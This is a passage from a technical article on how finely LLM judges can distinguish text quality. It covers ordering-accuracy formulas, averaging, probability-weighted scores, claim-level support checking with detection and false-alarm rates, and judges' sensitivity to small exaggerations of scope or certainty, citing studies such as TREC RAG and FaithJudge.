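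A simple formula links this noise to ordering accuracy. Suppose a judge's average scores for two texts differ by d in the right direction, and each single score varies around its average with a standard deviation of s. If the variation is normal and independent, the difference between two single scores has an average of d and a standard deviation of s√2. The judge orders the texts correctly when this difference is above zero, so

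ordering accuracy = Φ(d / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A gap of half a standard deviation gives 64%, a gap of one gives 76%, and a gap of two gives 92%. To reach the 75% threshold for resolution, the gap must be about .95s. To reach 95%, it must be about 2.3s.

If the effect of false sentences is proportional to their number, as assumed earlier, two false sentences would lower the single-score prompt's rating in ConQRet by about .12 on a scale from 0 to 1. If s is .15, the judge would then order the two health care arguments correctly 71% of the time. With the document-by-document prompt, the rating would fall by only about .016, and the judge would order them correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

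The formula treats scores as continuous, but it also helps explain why a longer scale helped so little. Rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of roughly the step size divided by √12, or about .07 for five levels and .03 for 10 when the scale is rescaled to 0 to 1. When the judge's own noise is .15, the rounding error hardly matters. For a gap of .12, going from five levels to 10 raises ordering accuracy only from about 69.5% to 71%, counting ties as half.

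The number of levels would matter much more for a judge with no noise. On the five-level scale, such a judge would give different scores to two texts .12 apart only if a rounding boundary fell between them, which would happen about 48% of the time. On the 10-level scale, it would always give them different scores. Finer scales should therefore become more useful as judges become less noisy, if the judges use the extra levels.

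### What averaging can and cannot fix

An obvious response to noise is to rate each text several times and average the results. A single score consists of three parts:

score = true quality + the judge's fixed error on this text + random noise.

Averaging n scores leaves the true quality and the fixed error unchanged but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to s/√n, so ordering accuracy becomes Φ(d√n / (s√2)). With the figures above, the single-score prompt would reach 75% accuracy on the health care arguments after two ratings of each argument, while the document-by-document prompt would need about 80 ratings of each.

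Averaging can also make a wrong order more certain. Suppose one argument is better by .04, but the judge always rates the other .06 too high because of its confident style. The average gap is then .02 in the wrong direction. One rating of each argument gives the right order 46% of the time, but averaging 100 ratings of each gives it only 17% of the time. If both arguments get full marks on every run, averaging doesn't help, because their average scores are also tied.

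The two health care arguments share 30 of their 32 sentences, so most of the judge's fixed error would be the same for both and cancel out, which would not happen if the arguments had been written independently.

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), averaging repeated ratings left most of the problem unsolved. Four open models rated proposed solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10, with 64 independent ratings per solution. Averaging 64 ratings cuts random noise to an eighth of that in a single rating, but a correct solution still ranked above a wrong one only 66–71% of the time, depending on the model.

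The researchers then gave the same models each solution as an example, asked them to solve closely related problems, and scored the solution by how often they succeeded. For GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the figure from 71% to 80%. The model could therefore extract more information about the solutions than its ratings showed, and collecting more ratings would not have supplied it.

Averaging over different judges can remove errors that they do not share. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 graduate students score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six test sets. For article summaries, the reliability of the students' average was .93 out of a maximum of 1, while the reliability of the models' average was only .57.

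Part of that difference comes from the size of the groups. The standard correction for this gives a reliability of about .53 for a single student and .18 for a single model. Even after this correction, the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still disagreed much more about the summaries than the students did. On tasks with clearer answers, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing, the models were about as consistent as the students. These figures are rough because each task had only 25 items.

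### Why a judge can rank systems but not answers

The same kind of independent noise affects how many answers are needed to rank two AI systems by their average scores. If each system produces N answers and individual scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/N). Here s includes real differences between the answers as well as noise, since some questions are harder than others.

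A common standard is that a test should detect a true difference 80% of the time while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is none. This requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus .84 for the 80%). Setting d = 2.8s√(2/N) and solving for N gives

N = 2(2.8s/d)² answers per system.

With s = .15 and d = .02, N is about 880. According to the ordering formula, the same judge would correctly order a single pair of answers with that gap only 54% of the time. So a judge that is nearly useless for choosing between two answers can still rank two systems quite well if the test is large enough. If both systems answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of .5, about 440 questions are enough, because differences in difficulty between questions partly cancel out.

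In ELITR-Bench, Thonet and colleagues tested an early version of Prometheus alongside GPT-4. Prometheus's scores had a correlation of only .2 to .3 with the human scores, yet it ranked the three meeting assistants in the same order as GPT-4, the expert and the crowd workers did. It had 130 answers from each assistant to score, and the assistants differed widely, with expert averages of 7.9, 6.2 and 4.6 out of 10. A judge that guessed would also get the order right one time in six.

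Small tests are less reliable. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) compared three systems that answer questions about a series of meetings. On 32 questions, an LLM judge and a human rater agreed on the best system but disagreed on the order of the other two. By the formula, reliably detecting a difference with 32 answers per system requires a true difference of .7 standard deviations, or somewhat less here because the systems answered the same questions. Two systems closer than that can easily swap ranks by chance, so the disagreement does not show that either rater was wrong.

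Scoring more answers cannot correct a judge's preference that affects one system more than the other. If a judge adds 0.03 to the score of every answer in a certain style and only one system writes that way, a larger test will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Using the probabilities behind the score

One remedy is to keep the probabilities that a whole-number score discards. The probability-weighted score is

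S = Σ k · p(k),

where k runs over the possible scores and p(k) is the model's probability of giving that score. In the health care example, the clean argument gets 4 × .60 + 5 × .40 = 4.40 and the altered one gets 4 × .75 + 5 × .25 = 4.25. The tie is gone, and the judge has to read each argument only once. When the judge gives its score straight away, this is also the average that an unlimited number of random draws would approach.

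Another way to find the missing information is to train a probe. A probe is a small classifier that uses the judge's internal activations, the numbers its network computes before it produces a rating, to predict which answers are better. Training it requires answers that someone has already labelled as better or worse.

Girrbach and colleagues tested both methods on 10 collections of answer pairs. The table gives average ordering accuracy, with ties in the ordinary ratings broken at random. The probes were trained on the same preference collection as before.

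| Judge | Ordinary rating, 1–10 | Probability-weighted | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | .76 | .80 | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | .78 | .82 | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | .74 | .80 | .80 |
| Qwen3 14B | .74 | .64 | .78 |
| Prometheus 7B | .66 | no usable output | .73 |

Probability weighting added four to six percentage points for three of the judges, several times the gain from a longer scale. But it lowered Qwen3 14B's result by 10 percentage points, and Prometheus did not follow the prompt. The method is worth testing on pairs with a known order before use.

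The probes improved average results with all three models tested, but the effect varied widely between collections. With Qwen3 14B, accuracy rose from .61 to .90 on one collection and fell from .79 to .68 on another. A probe may have learned what good answers look like in its training data, and that may not apply to other collections.

Girrbach and colleagues also set a harder task, in which judges scored 22 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and compared the resulting rankings with GPT-5-mini's. Probability weighting raised the rank correlation from .30 to .45 for Llama 70B and from .40 to .48 for Selene. For Qwen3 14B, the correlation fell from .40 to −.15, while a probe on the same model's activations reached .46. The activations evidently contained information about quality that the output probabilities did not reflect. Even the best of these correlations is modest, so most of the finer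 ordering remained unreliable when measured against GPT-5-mini's rankings.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined probability weighting with a 100-point scale and counted how often a judge's ratings conflicted with its own pairwise verdicts on the same answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, conflicts fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. This drop may overstate the improvement in judgement, because a tie in the ratings counts as a conflict whenever the judge picks a winner in the pairwise comparison. Any method that breaks ties will therefore tend to reduce the count, even if it breaks some of them the wrong way.

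The gain in accuracy was smaller. Wang and colleagues compared the new scores and the ordinary ones with reference scores that people had reviewed. For the same judge, the new scores were closer 51.8% of the time on a 5-point scale and 54.5% of the time on a 100-point scale.

Probability weighting can recover a difference only if the judge detects it. If the model doesn't distinguish the invented statistic in the health care argument from a real one, the two sets of probabilities will be nearly the same, and so will the weighted scores. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

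### Comparing two texts directly

A pairwise comparison uses no scale, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether an argument deserves a 4 or a 5. But the judge may name a winner even when the two texts are equally good, as Usami and colleagues' test showed.

The verdicts may also contradict each other. Wang and colleagues had judges compare every pair in sets of answers, in both orders, and recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. GPT-4o produced at least one contradiction in 11.7% of sets of four and 24.3% of sets of five. These figures fell to 2.8% and 6.0% when they instead added up each verdict's probability across the two orders and chose the most probable verdict. As with the ratings, accuracy improved much less than consistency. Agreement with the human-checked ranking rose only from 78.7% to 81.5%.

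Many of these contradictions involve ties. The judge calls A and B equal, calls B and C equal, and then prefers A to C. Wang and colleagues count this as an inconsistency, but a sensible judge with limited resolution would do the same. Suppose A, B and C contain zero, one and two false sentences, and the judge can detect only a gap of two or more. It will tie A with B and B with C, but prefer A to C. Forcing the judge to break such ties hides its limited resolution but doesn't help it detect smaller differences.

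Pairwise comparison also requires many more calls to the judge. Rating 22 answers takes 22 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 462. Comparing only some of the pairs takes fewer calls but leaves more of the ranking to inference. Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of ratings and of pairwise verdicts in different ways, so their figures don't show how much accuracy the pairwise format adds.

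### Fewer levels with clearer definitions

Shortening a rating scale does not by itself improve its resolution. Merging levels cannot reveal a difference that the longer scale missed, and it may hide one that the longer scale showed. Perez Tapia and colleagues, citing ELITR-Bench, chose a scale of 0 to 2 on the grounds that a judge can distinguish only about three levels. A good reason to use a short scale is that it makes scores easier to define and check.

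*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* suggests that three levels can be too few. Seven judges rated chatbot replies for naturalness, coherence and engagingness. Their ratings counted as reliable if they spread the replies out and stayed similar when the prompt changed slightly. On a three-point scale, reliability was between .57 and .87, where 1 is perfect. It rose to between .90 and .95 on a five-point scale, with no consistent further gain on a seven-point scale. A judge with a stable bias could do well on this measure, so the result does not show that a five-point scale puts more replies in the right order.

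The same judges rated groundedness only as yes or no, with reliability between .70 and .73. Combining more detailed instructions with step-by-step reasoning lowered reliability for six of the seven judges, in one case to .49. A longer prompt therefore does not necessarily make a judge more sensitive, although a yes-or-no rating leaves little room for improvement.

The evidence on which range of numbers to use is weaker. Li and colleagues found that models agreed best with people on a scale of 0–5 (.853), followed by 0–100 (.840) and 0–10 (.805). Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the study compared ranges rather than numbers of levels. The order varied between tasks, and 0–10 was best for open-ended questions. These small differences don't justify preferring one range for every purpose.

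Telling the judge what a score means has a clearer effect. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score to any answer that was fully correct or excellent. They compared its scores on a 6.2–7.2 scale with its scores on a 0–5 scale. On a set of math problems, the instruction cut the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from 64.8% to 3.2%. On the open-ended Arena-Hard prompts, where "fully correct" has a less definite meaning, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

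Groundedness can also have a definite meaning, for example if a judge may give the top mark only when the documents support every figure and finding in the argument. Only the clean health care argument then qualifies for the top mark, so even a short scale can separate it from the altered one if the judge finds at least one of the false sentences. An argument with two false sentences might still get the same score as one with three, but counting the supported claims would separate those as well.

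## Checking an answer claim by claim

Claim-level checking replaces one overall rating with a separate decision about each claim, so a good general impression can no longer hide the two false sentences in the health care argument. But a 32-sentence argument needs at least 32 decisions, and each of them can be wrong.

### The four steps

The first step is to split the text into claims, which language models do well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. All but one matched the answer, 397 made sense on their own, and the model missed only three claims.

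Deciding how finely to split an answer is harder. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a sentence with several parts is not split, the checker may pass it on evidence for only some of them. For example, "Universal coverage would have saved 212,000 lives and halved the cost of care" might pass on evidence for the lives saved alone.

Taking sentences out of context can cause the opposite error. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) had GPT-4 rate how faithful texts were to their sources. When it rated 1,393 single sentences from faithful texts, it gave 6.8% of them the lowest score, mainly because a lone sentence is incomplete. For example, it objected that "No further assistance was requested", a sentence from the summary of a customer service chat, did not capture the essence of the conversation. That is true but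 irrelevant to whether the chat supports the sentence. At a rate of 6.8%, an argument with 32 supported sentences would get about two false alarms.

The second step is to find the evidence for each claim. If the checker gets the wrong passage, a supported claim looks unsupported. Sentences that combine sources are a particular problem. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems, had a 2025 track on reports written from news in several languages. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), a sentence counted as supported only if each document it cited fully supported it alone, so a sentence that correctly combined facts from two articles would fail. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into parts helped when each part had its own matching evidence and the verdicts on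 the parts were reliable. With coarser evidence or noisy verdicts, splitting could make no difference or make the results worse.

The third step is the verdict, which most of this section is about. The fourth is to average the verdicts into a score, which depends on which sentences are counted. In the 2024 TREC evaluation described below, full support earned 1 point, partial support .5 and no support 0. Suppose an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one with no citation. It scores .75 if only the cited sentences are counted and .50 if all three are. One real submission scored .698 by the first method and .445 by the second.

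The share of claims that are supported also gives every claim equal weight, and padding can raise it. If a writer adds 32 obvious, well-supported sentences to the health care argument that contains two false ones, its supported share rises from 93.75% to 96.9%, even though both false sentences remain.

### From error rates to ordering accuracy

Suppose a share u of a text's sentences is unsupported. The judge flags a share t of those (its detection rate) and a share f of the supported ones (its false-alarm rate). The expected flagged share is therefore

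tu + f(1 − u) = f + (t − f)u.

A perfect judge has t = 1 and f = 0, so its flagged share equals u. With any other judge, a clean text gets flags, and each additional unsupported sentence adds t − f flags on average instead of one.

Take t = .80 and f = .05, which would be respectable for most of the judges in this section. In a 32-sentence argument with k unsupported sentences, the expected number of flags is 1.6 + .75k. If the judge's errors are independent, the number of flags has a variance of

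V(k) = (32 − k)f(1 − f) + kt(1 − t).

Using a normal approximation, the chance that the argument with k unsupported sentences gets more flags than a clean one is Φ(.75k / √(V(0) + V(k))):

| Unsupported sentences | 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of flags | 1.6 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Ordered correctly against a clean argument | – | 80% | 98% | almost always |

The approximation effectively counts a tie as half a success. An exact calculation for two unsupported sentences gives 72% correct, 15% tied and 13% wrong.

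So a judge with ordinary error rates can succeed at every coarse step and still be unreliable at the fine ones. Dhole and colleagues saw this pattern when they went from 0, 5 and 20 false sentences to finer steps. Their prompts did not check each sentence separately, so the claim-by-claim model can't explain their result in detail. But it makes the result unsurprising without assuming that judges have a special difficulty with small differences.

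False alarms lower ordering accuracy more than misses do here, because nearly all the sentences in a good text are supported and each one is a chance for a false alarm. Raising the detection rate t from .80 to .95 while the false-alarm rate f stays at .05 increases ordering accuracy for two unsupported sentences from 80% to about 85%. Lowering f from .05 to .01 while t stays at .80 increases it to about 93%. Making both changes increases it to 97%.

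The same errors make a strict filter nearly unusable. A judge with a false-alarm rate of .05 flags at least one sentence in 81% of clean 32-sentence arguments (1 − .95³²), so a company that rejected every flagged answer would throw away most of its good ones. A reader also can't assume that any single flag is right. In the argument with two false sentences, an average of 1.6 flags are right and 1.5 are wrong. In the argument with 20, 16 are right and .6 are wrong, so a much larger share of the same judge's flags are right when the text has more false sentences.

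### When errors occur together

The calculation above assumes that the errors are independent. Correlated errors can make the ordering better or worse, depending on which ones are correlated.

As with overall ratings, errors on the sentences that the two health care arguments share can cancel out. If the judge checks each sentence separately and always gives the same verdict on the same sentence, only the two sentences that differ can change the order. The judge then orders the pair correctly 93% of the time, ties it 7% of the time and gets it wrong less than 1% of the time. Claim-level checking is therefore better suited to comparing a draft with an edited version than to comparing two answers that a model wrote separately.

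A judge's errors within one text can also be correlated. If the judge misreads a table in one article, it may wrongly flag every sentence that relies on the table. If the errors on any two sentences have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of flags grows by a factor of about 1 + 31ρ. Even a correlation of .05 multiplies the variance by 2.55. Ordering accuracy then falls from 80% to 70% for two unsupported sentences and from 98% to 89% for five, but hardly changes for 20.

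Adding judges to a panel helps less when they tend to make the same errors. If three judges with the rates above made independent errors, a majority vote would detect 90% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flag less than 1% of the others. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on a very similar task, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. On one set of 1,000 items, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On another set, the best model was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel.

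The average correlation between two models' errors on the first set was .391. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives 2.18 for Kohli's nine. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Some of these may not be plain mistakes. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so the models may sometimes have sided with a large minority.

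Similarly, the ten open models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten verdicts from the same model on the same answer were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts.

### Human and model verdicts on the same sentences

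To measure t and f, researchers need to know which sentences the sources support, and they usually ask people. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o on 45 submissions answering 36 questions. Both gave each sentence one of three labels (full, partial or no support), based on the first passage it cited. For 22 questions, trained assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology labelled 6,742 sentences from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own.

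The two agreed on 56% of sentences when the assessors worked from scratch. Given how often each used each label, chance alone would produce about 34%. The full breakdown is below, with four of the cells worked out by subtraction from the label totals:

| Share of all sentences | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Assessor: partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
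| Assessor: none | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

In about 83% of the disagreements, either the assessor or GPT-4o had chosen partial support. Most often, the assessor saw no support for a sentence and GPT-4o saw some. Splitting sentences into single claims should remove some of these disagreements, since a half-supported sentence would often become one supported claim and one unsupported claim. Others would remain, since GPT-4o sometimes chose partial support merely because the passage was on the same theme.

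If the assessors were always right, GPT-4o's error rates would be poor. It would detect 73% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flag 25% of supported ones if anything less than full support counts as unsupported, or 39% and 7% if only "no support" counts. With either pair of rates, the error model gives an ordering accuracy of only 61–62% for two unsupported sentences out of 32.

But the assessors were not always right. Thakur and colleagues had another person label, from scratch, 537 sentences on which the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. For sentences from the first 22 questions, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The assessor marked the sentence as unsupported, although the passage gives both ages. Thakur and colleagues attribute such errors to careless reading, and suspect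 that assessors sometimes relied on their own knowledge instead of the passage.

They conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative. The recheck supports a weaker claim, that GPT-4o was no worse than a trained assessor who has thousands of passages to get through. The independent reader rejected GPT-4o's label in nearly half of the disputed cases. Even if this reader accepted every label on which the first two agreed, the match with GPT-4o would be only about 78% overall. The reader was also just one person, and half of their labels were full support, while GPT-4o leaned toward partial support and the assessors toward no support.

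Agreement rose to 72% on the 14 questions where assessors saw GPT-4o's label first. This may not mean the labels improved, because people tend to accept a suggestion unless it is clearly wrong, and these were different questions.

Mistakes in the human labels can badly distort a judge's measured error rates. Suppose 10% of sentences are truly unsupported, and human labellers catch all of these but also mark 5% of the supported sentences as unsupported. A judge that actually detects 80% of unsupported sentences will then appear to detect only 57%, because it correctly passes many of the mislabelled sentences and these count as misses.

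This matters much less for ranking systems. The two sets of labels put the 45 submissions in similar orders, but scores for single answers varied widely. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was above .79, meaning they agreed on about nine in ten pairs of submissions. A year later, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found that relevance judgements from a panel of newer models also ranked whole systems much as people did but were noisier on single questions.

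### Locating the unsupported part

A judge that marks a sentence as unsupported may have found the real error or objected to something harmless. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) therefore asked four models from 2024 to describe every unsupported detail in about 1,300 short news summaries. GPT-4o then matched these descriptions against the researchers' list of errors. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of its objections were right.

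The researchers' own list of errors is evidence that people can miss many errors when labeling. The researchers started with an existing dataset in which people had marked the errors. A language model then suggested more, and the researchers added those they could confirm, which raised the total by 31%. Of 500 summaries that people had passed as consistent, 128 contained at least one error. Because a model suggested the additions, the list still omits errors that both people and models overlook.

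Many of the errors that the judges missed were true claims that the article did not support. For example, if an article mentions only "an asteroid" and the summary correctly names it as Ryugu, a model that already knows the name tends to accept it. When the researchers replaced such details with false ones of the same kind, the judge detected 88.1% of them. Some of that rise may be luck, since the judge had missed all of these cases before, but luck is unlikely to explain most of it. A judge's detection rate t therefore depends on whether the unsupported claims are true.

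The common false alarms were about facts that the article implied but did not state. Others were about details that the summary left out, even though the prompt had told the models to check only what was in the summary.

Splitting the summaries into single facts did not help. The average F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were right, was .55 with splitting and .60 when the models reasoned freely about the whole summary. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that suggest a reason. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of supported texts that the judge passes, so guessing scores 50%. Over four datasets, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.8% when it checked separate claims and at most 58.6% when it checked whole summaries. GPT-4o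 scored 73.0% on separate claims and up to 77.4% on whole summaries. Splitting seems to help weak judges more than strong ones, although the prompts also differed, which may account for some of the difference. Most of these texts were short, and a strong judge that can check a three-sentence summary as a whole may still need to split a 32-sentence argument.

In Peisakhovsky and colleagues' study, models found fewer errors when they first had to decide whether a summary contained any, and listed them only if the answer was yes. The average share of errors found fell from 57% to 42%. The models' yes-or-no verdicts were also better when they had to list the errors first.

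### Labelled examples and rubrics

Tamber and colleagues improved their judge by showing it how people had labelled similar texts. They used 75 articles, each with summaries from ten models, on which earlier detectors had often disagreed. To judge one summary, their method, FaithJudge, gives the model the other nine summaries of the same article with the errors people had marked in them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without examples. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors and 27 of the 203 clean ones, a detection rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 13%. These rates are for whole summaries, so they can't be used in the sentence model above.

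The gain was smaller on ordinary material. For example, balanced accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.4% on questions answered from supplied passages. On the difficult set, the examples did not help Llama 3.1 8B. More examples mainly raised the detection rate, with a small increase in false alarms. But even with examples, o3-mini flagged only 34 of 84 summaries whose additions were unsupported but true. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found the same weakness.

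The method's main limit is that someone must first label other answers based on the same source. This is practical for a leaderboard that gives every new model the same articles, but the method can't check an answer to a question that nobody has asked before. Some of the gain may also come from the judge recognising mistakes it has just seen marked, because models that summarise the same article may make the same mistakes.

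A rubric written for each question needs less human labour. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models answer misleading questions about audio clips. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, read a text description of each clip and a rubric defining which answers to that question would count as unsupported and which would not. For example, if a clip contains only a piano and the question asks which violin technique the player uses, an answer that names a technique is unsupported, but one that corrects the question or admits uncertainty is acceptable.

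Soi and colleagues added the parts of their judge one at a time and compared the verdicts with human labels. The rubric brought the largest gain. Six labelled examples and a revised prompt helped further, while web search made little difference. The final judge agreed with people 90.1% of the time, 4.2 percentage points less than people agreed with each other.

That figure probably makes the judge look somewhat better than it is. The researchers revised the rubrics and prompts by studying disagreements on the same human-labelled answers, and took the six examples from those answers too. The annotators could also see the rubric, which may have brought their labels and the judge's closer together. Sharing the rubric is not entirely a flaw, because many disputes over support are about where to draw the line, as the TREC labels showed, and a rubric settles that in advance. For the health care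 arguments, it could specify whether a sentence needs the exact figure from the article or a rounded one will do.

### Correcting an average

If t and f are known, the formula for the flagged share can be turned round. When a judge flags a share p of a system's sentences, the estimated unsupported share is

û = (p − f) / (t − f).

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, and apply it to the share of answers that a judge marks as correct. With t = .80 and f = .05, if the judge flags 8% of a system's sentences, an estimated 4% are unsupported, and if it flags 11% of another's, an estimated 8% are. The second system looks only slightly worse on the raw figures, but its estimated share of unsupported sentences is twice as high. For this judge, the raw share is too high when fewer than 20% of sentences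 are unsupported and too low when more than 20% are.

The correction doesn't change the ranking of answers or break ties, because it subtracts one constant from every score and divides the result by another. It also gives an imprecise estimate for any single answer. In a 32-sentence argument, three flags give an estimate of 1.9 unsupported sentences, and no flags give an estimate of minus 2.1. For an argument with two unsupported sentences, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.8 sentences, almost as large as the true count.

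Over 100 such arguments, the judge's independent errors mostly average out, and the standard error from this source falls to about 0.55 percentage points when the true share is 6.25%. Checking more answers does not reduce the uncertainty about t and f. If researchers estimate these two rates from 100 supported and 100 unsupported human-labelled sentences, the margin of error is about 5.6 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, nearly as large as the share itself. With 1,000 supported sentences and the same 100 unsupported ones, it falls to 2.3 points. When errors are rare, most of the labelling effort should go into measuring the false-alarm rate.

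The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. It becomes unstable when t and f are close together, because the formula divides by their difference (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a judge monitoring a company's AI agents flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the estimate is zero or negative whatever the true number is. The paper also warns against mixing units, such as correcting a count of single conversation turns with a detection rate measured on whole patterns of failure.

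The rates must also be the same for every system in a comparison. The correction works if one system makes more unsupported statements than another, but not if one system's unsupported statements are harder for the judge to detect. That is likely when one writing model knows more than the other, because the stronger model's unsupported additions will more often be true and the judge will miss more of them. Suppose 10% of each model's sentences are unsupported, and t is .80 for the weaker model and .50 for the stronger one. The judge will flag 12.5% of the weaker model's sentences and 9.5% of the stronger model's. A correction that uses .80 for both would estimate the stronger model's unsupported share at 6% instead of 10%.

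## Whether judges notice claims that go slightly beyond the evidence

Claim-level checking counts unsupported claims but, apart from an occasional label for partial support, doesn't measure how far each one goes beyond the evidence. Suppose a team tests a forecasting method in one river basin and gets promising but uncertain results. "The method may improve performance in this basin" is a fair summary. "The method may improve performance in all basins" extends the claim to basins the team didn't test. "The method substantially and consistently improves performance in this basin" stays within the tested basin but removes the uncertainty and claims that the effect is large and consistent. Both exaggerations keep the topic, the source and most of the wording of the fair summary.

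Language models often introduce errors like these. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model, an average of 30% to 49% of the new versions expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. When asked to report a scientific finding for a newspaper, two of the models changed the certainty about 75% of the time.

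### Two conditions on a valid judge

A judge of such sentences should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the wording, and change it when an edit takes the claim beyond the evidence. *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, the August 2026 study behind the basin example, gives each condition a number:

S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after a harmless edit (invariance)

R = the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should change it (response to real change).

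Neither score can be inferred from the other. A judge that approves every text has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless and both average .5, so a single combined score doesn't distinguish them. Even if developers made a judge whose verdicts never depended on length, layout or word order, it might still miss every exaggeration.

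R resembles the detection rate from claim-level checking, and 1 − S resembles the false-alarm rate. However, R and S compare the judge's verdicts on two versions of a text without checking either verdict against the right answer, so a verdict that changes in the wrong direction still counts towards R.

Moving the cut-off between passing and failing can make a judge that grades texts look more responsive. If one judge has an R of .50 and an S of .95, and another has an R of .60 and an S of .70, the second may simply change its verdict more often. The researchers therefore had every judge give grades, applied their own cut-offs to those grades, and compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least .90.

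They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured the second condition for judges before, but this overstates the gap in earlier work. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes FBI, a 2024 benchmark of 2,400 deliberately damaged answers in 22 categories. On average, LLM judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases. Dev and colleagues' test suite also includes both edits that should reverse a verdict and edits that should not. The August study adds a measurement of both numbers on the same judges, using very small edits whose effect people had confirmed.

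### Scope and strength edits

A scope edit makes a claim cover more cases. It may widen the population, extend the claim to a neighbouring field, strengthen a quantifier (such as changing "some" to "all"), or present a single observation as a general property. A strength edit makes a claim more definite about the same cases. It may remove a hedge, add an intensifier such as "markedly", or drop the conditions under which the effect appeared.

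One language model wrote the edits, changing one thing at a time and keeping the length within 10% of the original. A model from another family checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three people then each read all 478 pairs of sentences with the evidence, without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided which, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. Any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. The final test used the 246 of 288 meaningful edits and the 96 of 190 harmless ones that passed this human check.

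The human step was necessary because models are poor at this task. In an earlier version of the study, an edit passed only if the checking model classified it as making the claim stronger. The model rejected all 12 edits that did make the claim stronger, and its note on each one described the change but labeled it unimportant.

Seven judges from further model families then graded the sentences:

| Judge | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits | Same grade when repeated |
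|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .917 | .561 | .629 | .500 | .41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | .906 | .447 | .474 | .423 | .83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | .968 | .408 | .474 | .349 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | .958 | .309 | .405 | .223 | .96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | .906 | .245 | .362 | .140 | .68 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | .979 | .168 | .239 | .107 | .98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | .979 | .093 | .095 | .092 | .97 |
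| Average | .945 | .319 | .383 | .262 | |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of meaningful edits, which should have changed it. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the meaningful edits. When it graded the same sentence twice, the grades matched only 41% of the time, so some of its changes of verdict may be noise. But noise would also affect harmless edits, and its verdict changed after only 8.3% of those, so most of its response to the meaningful edits must be real.

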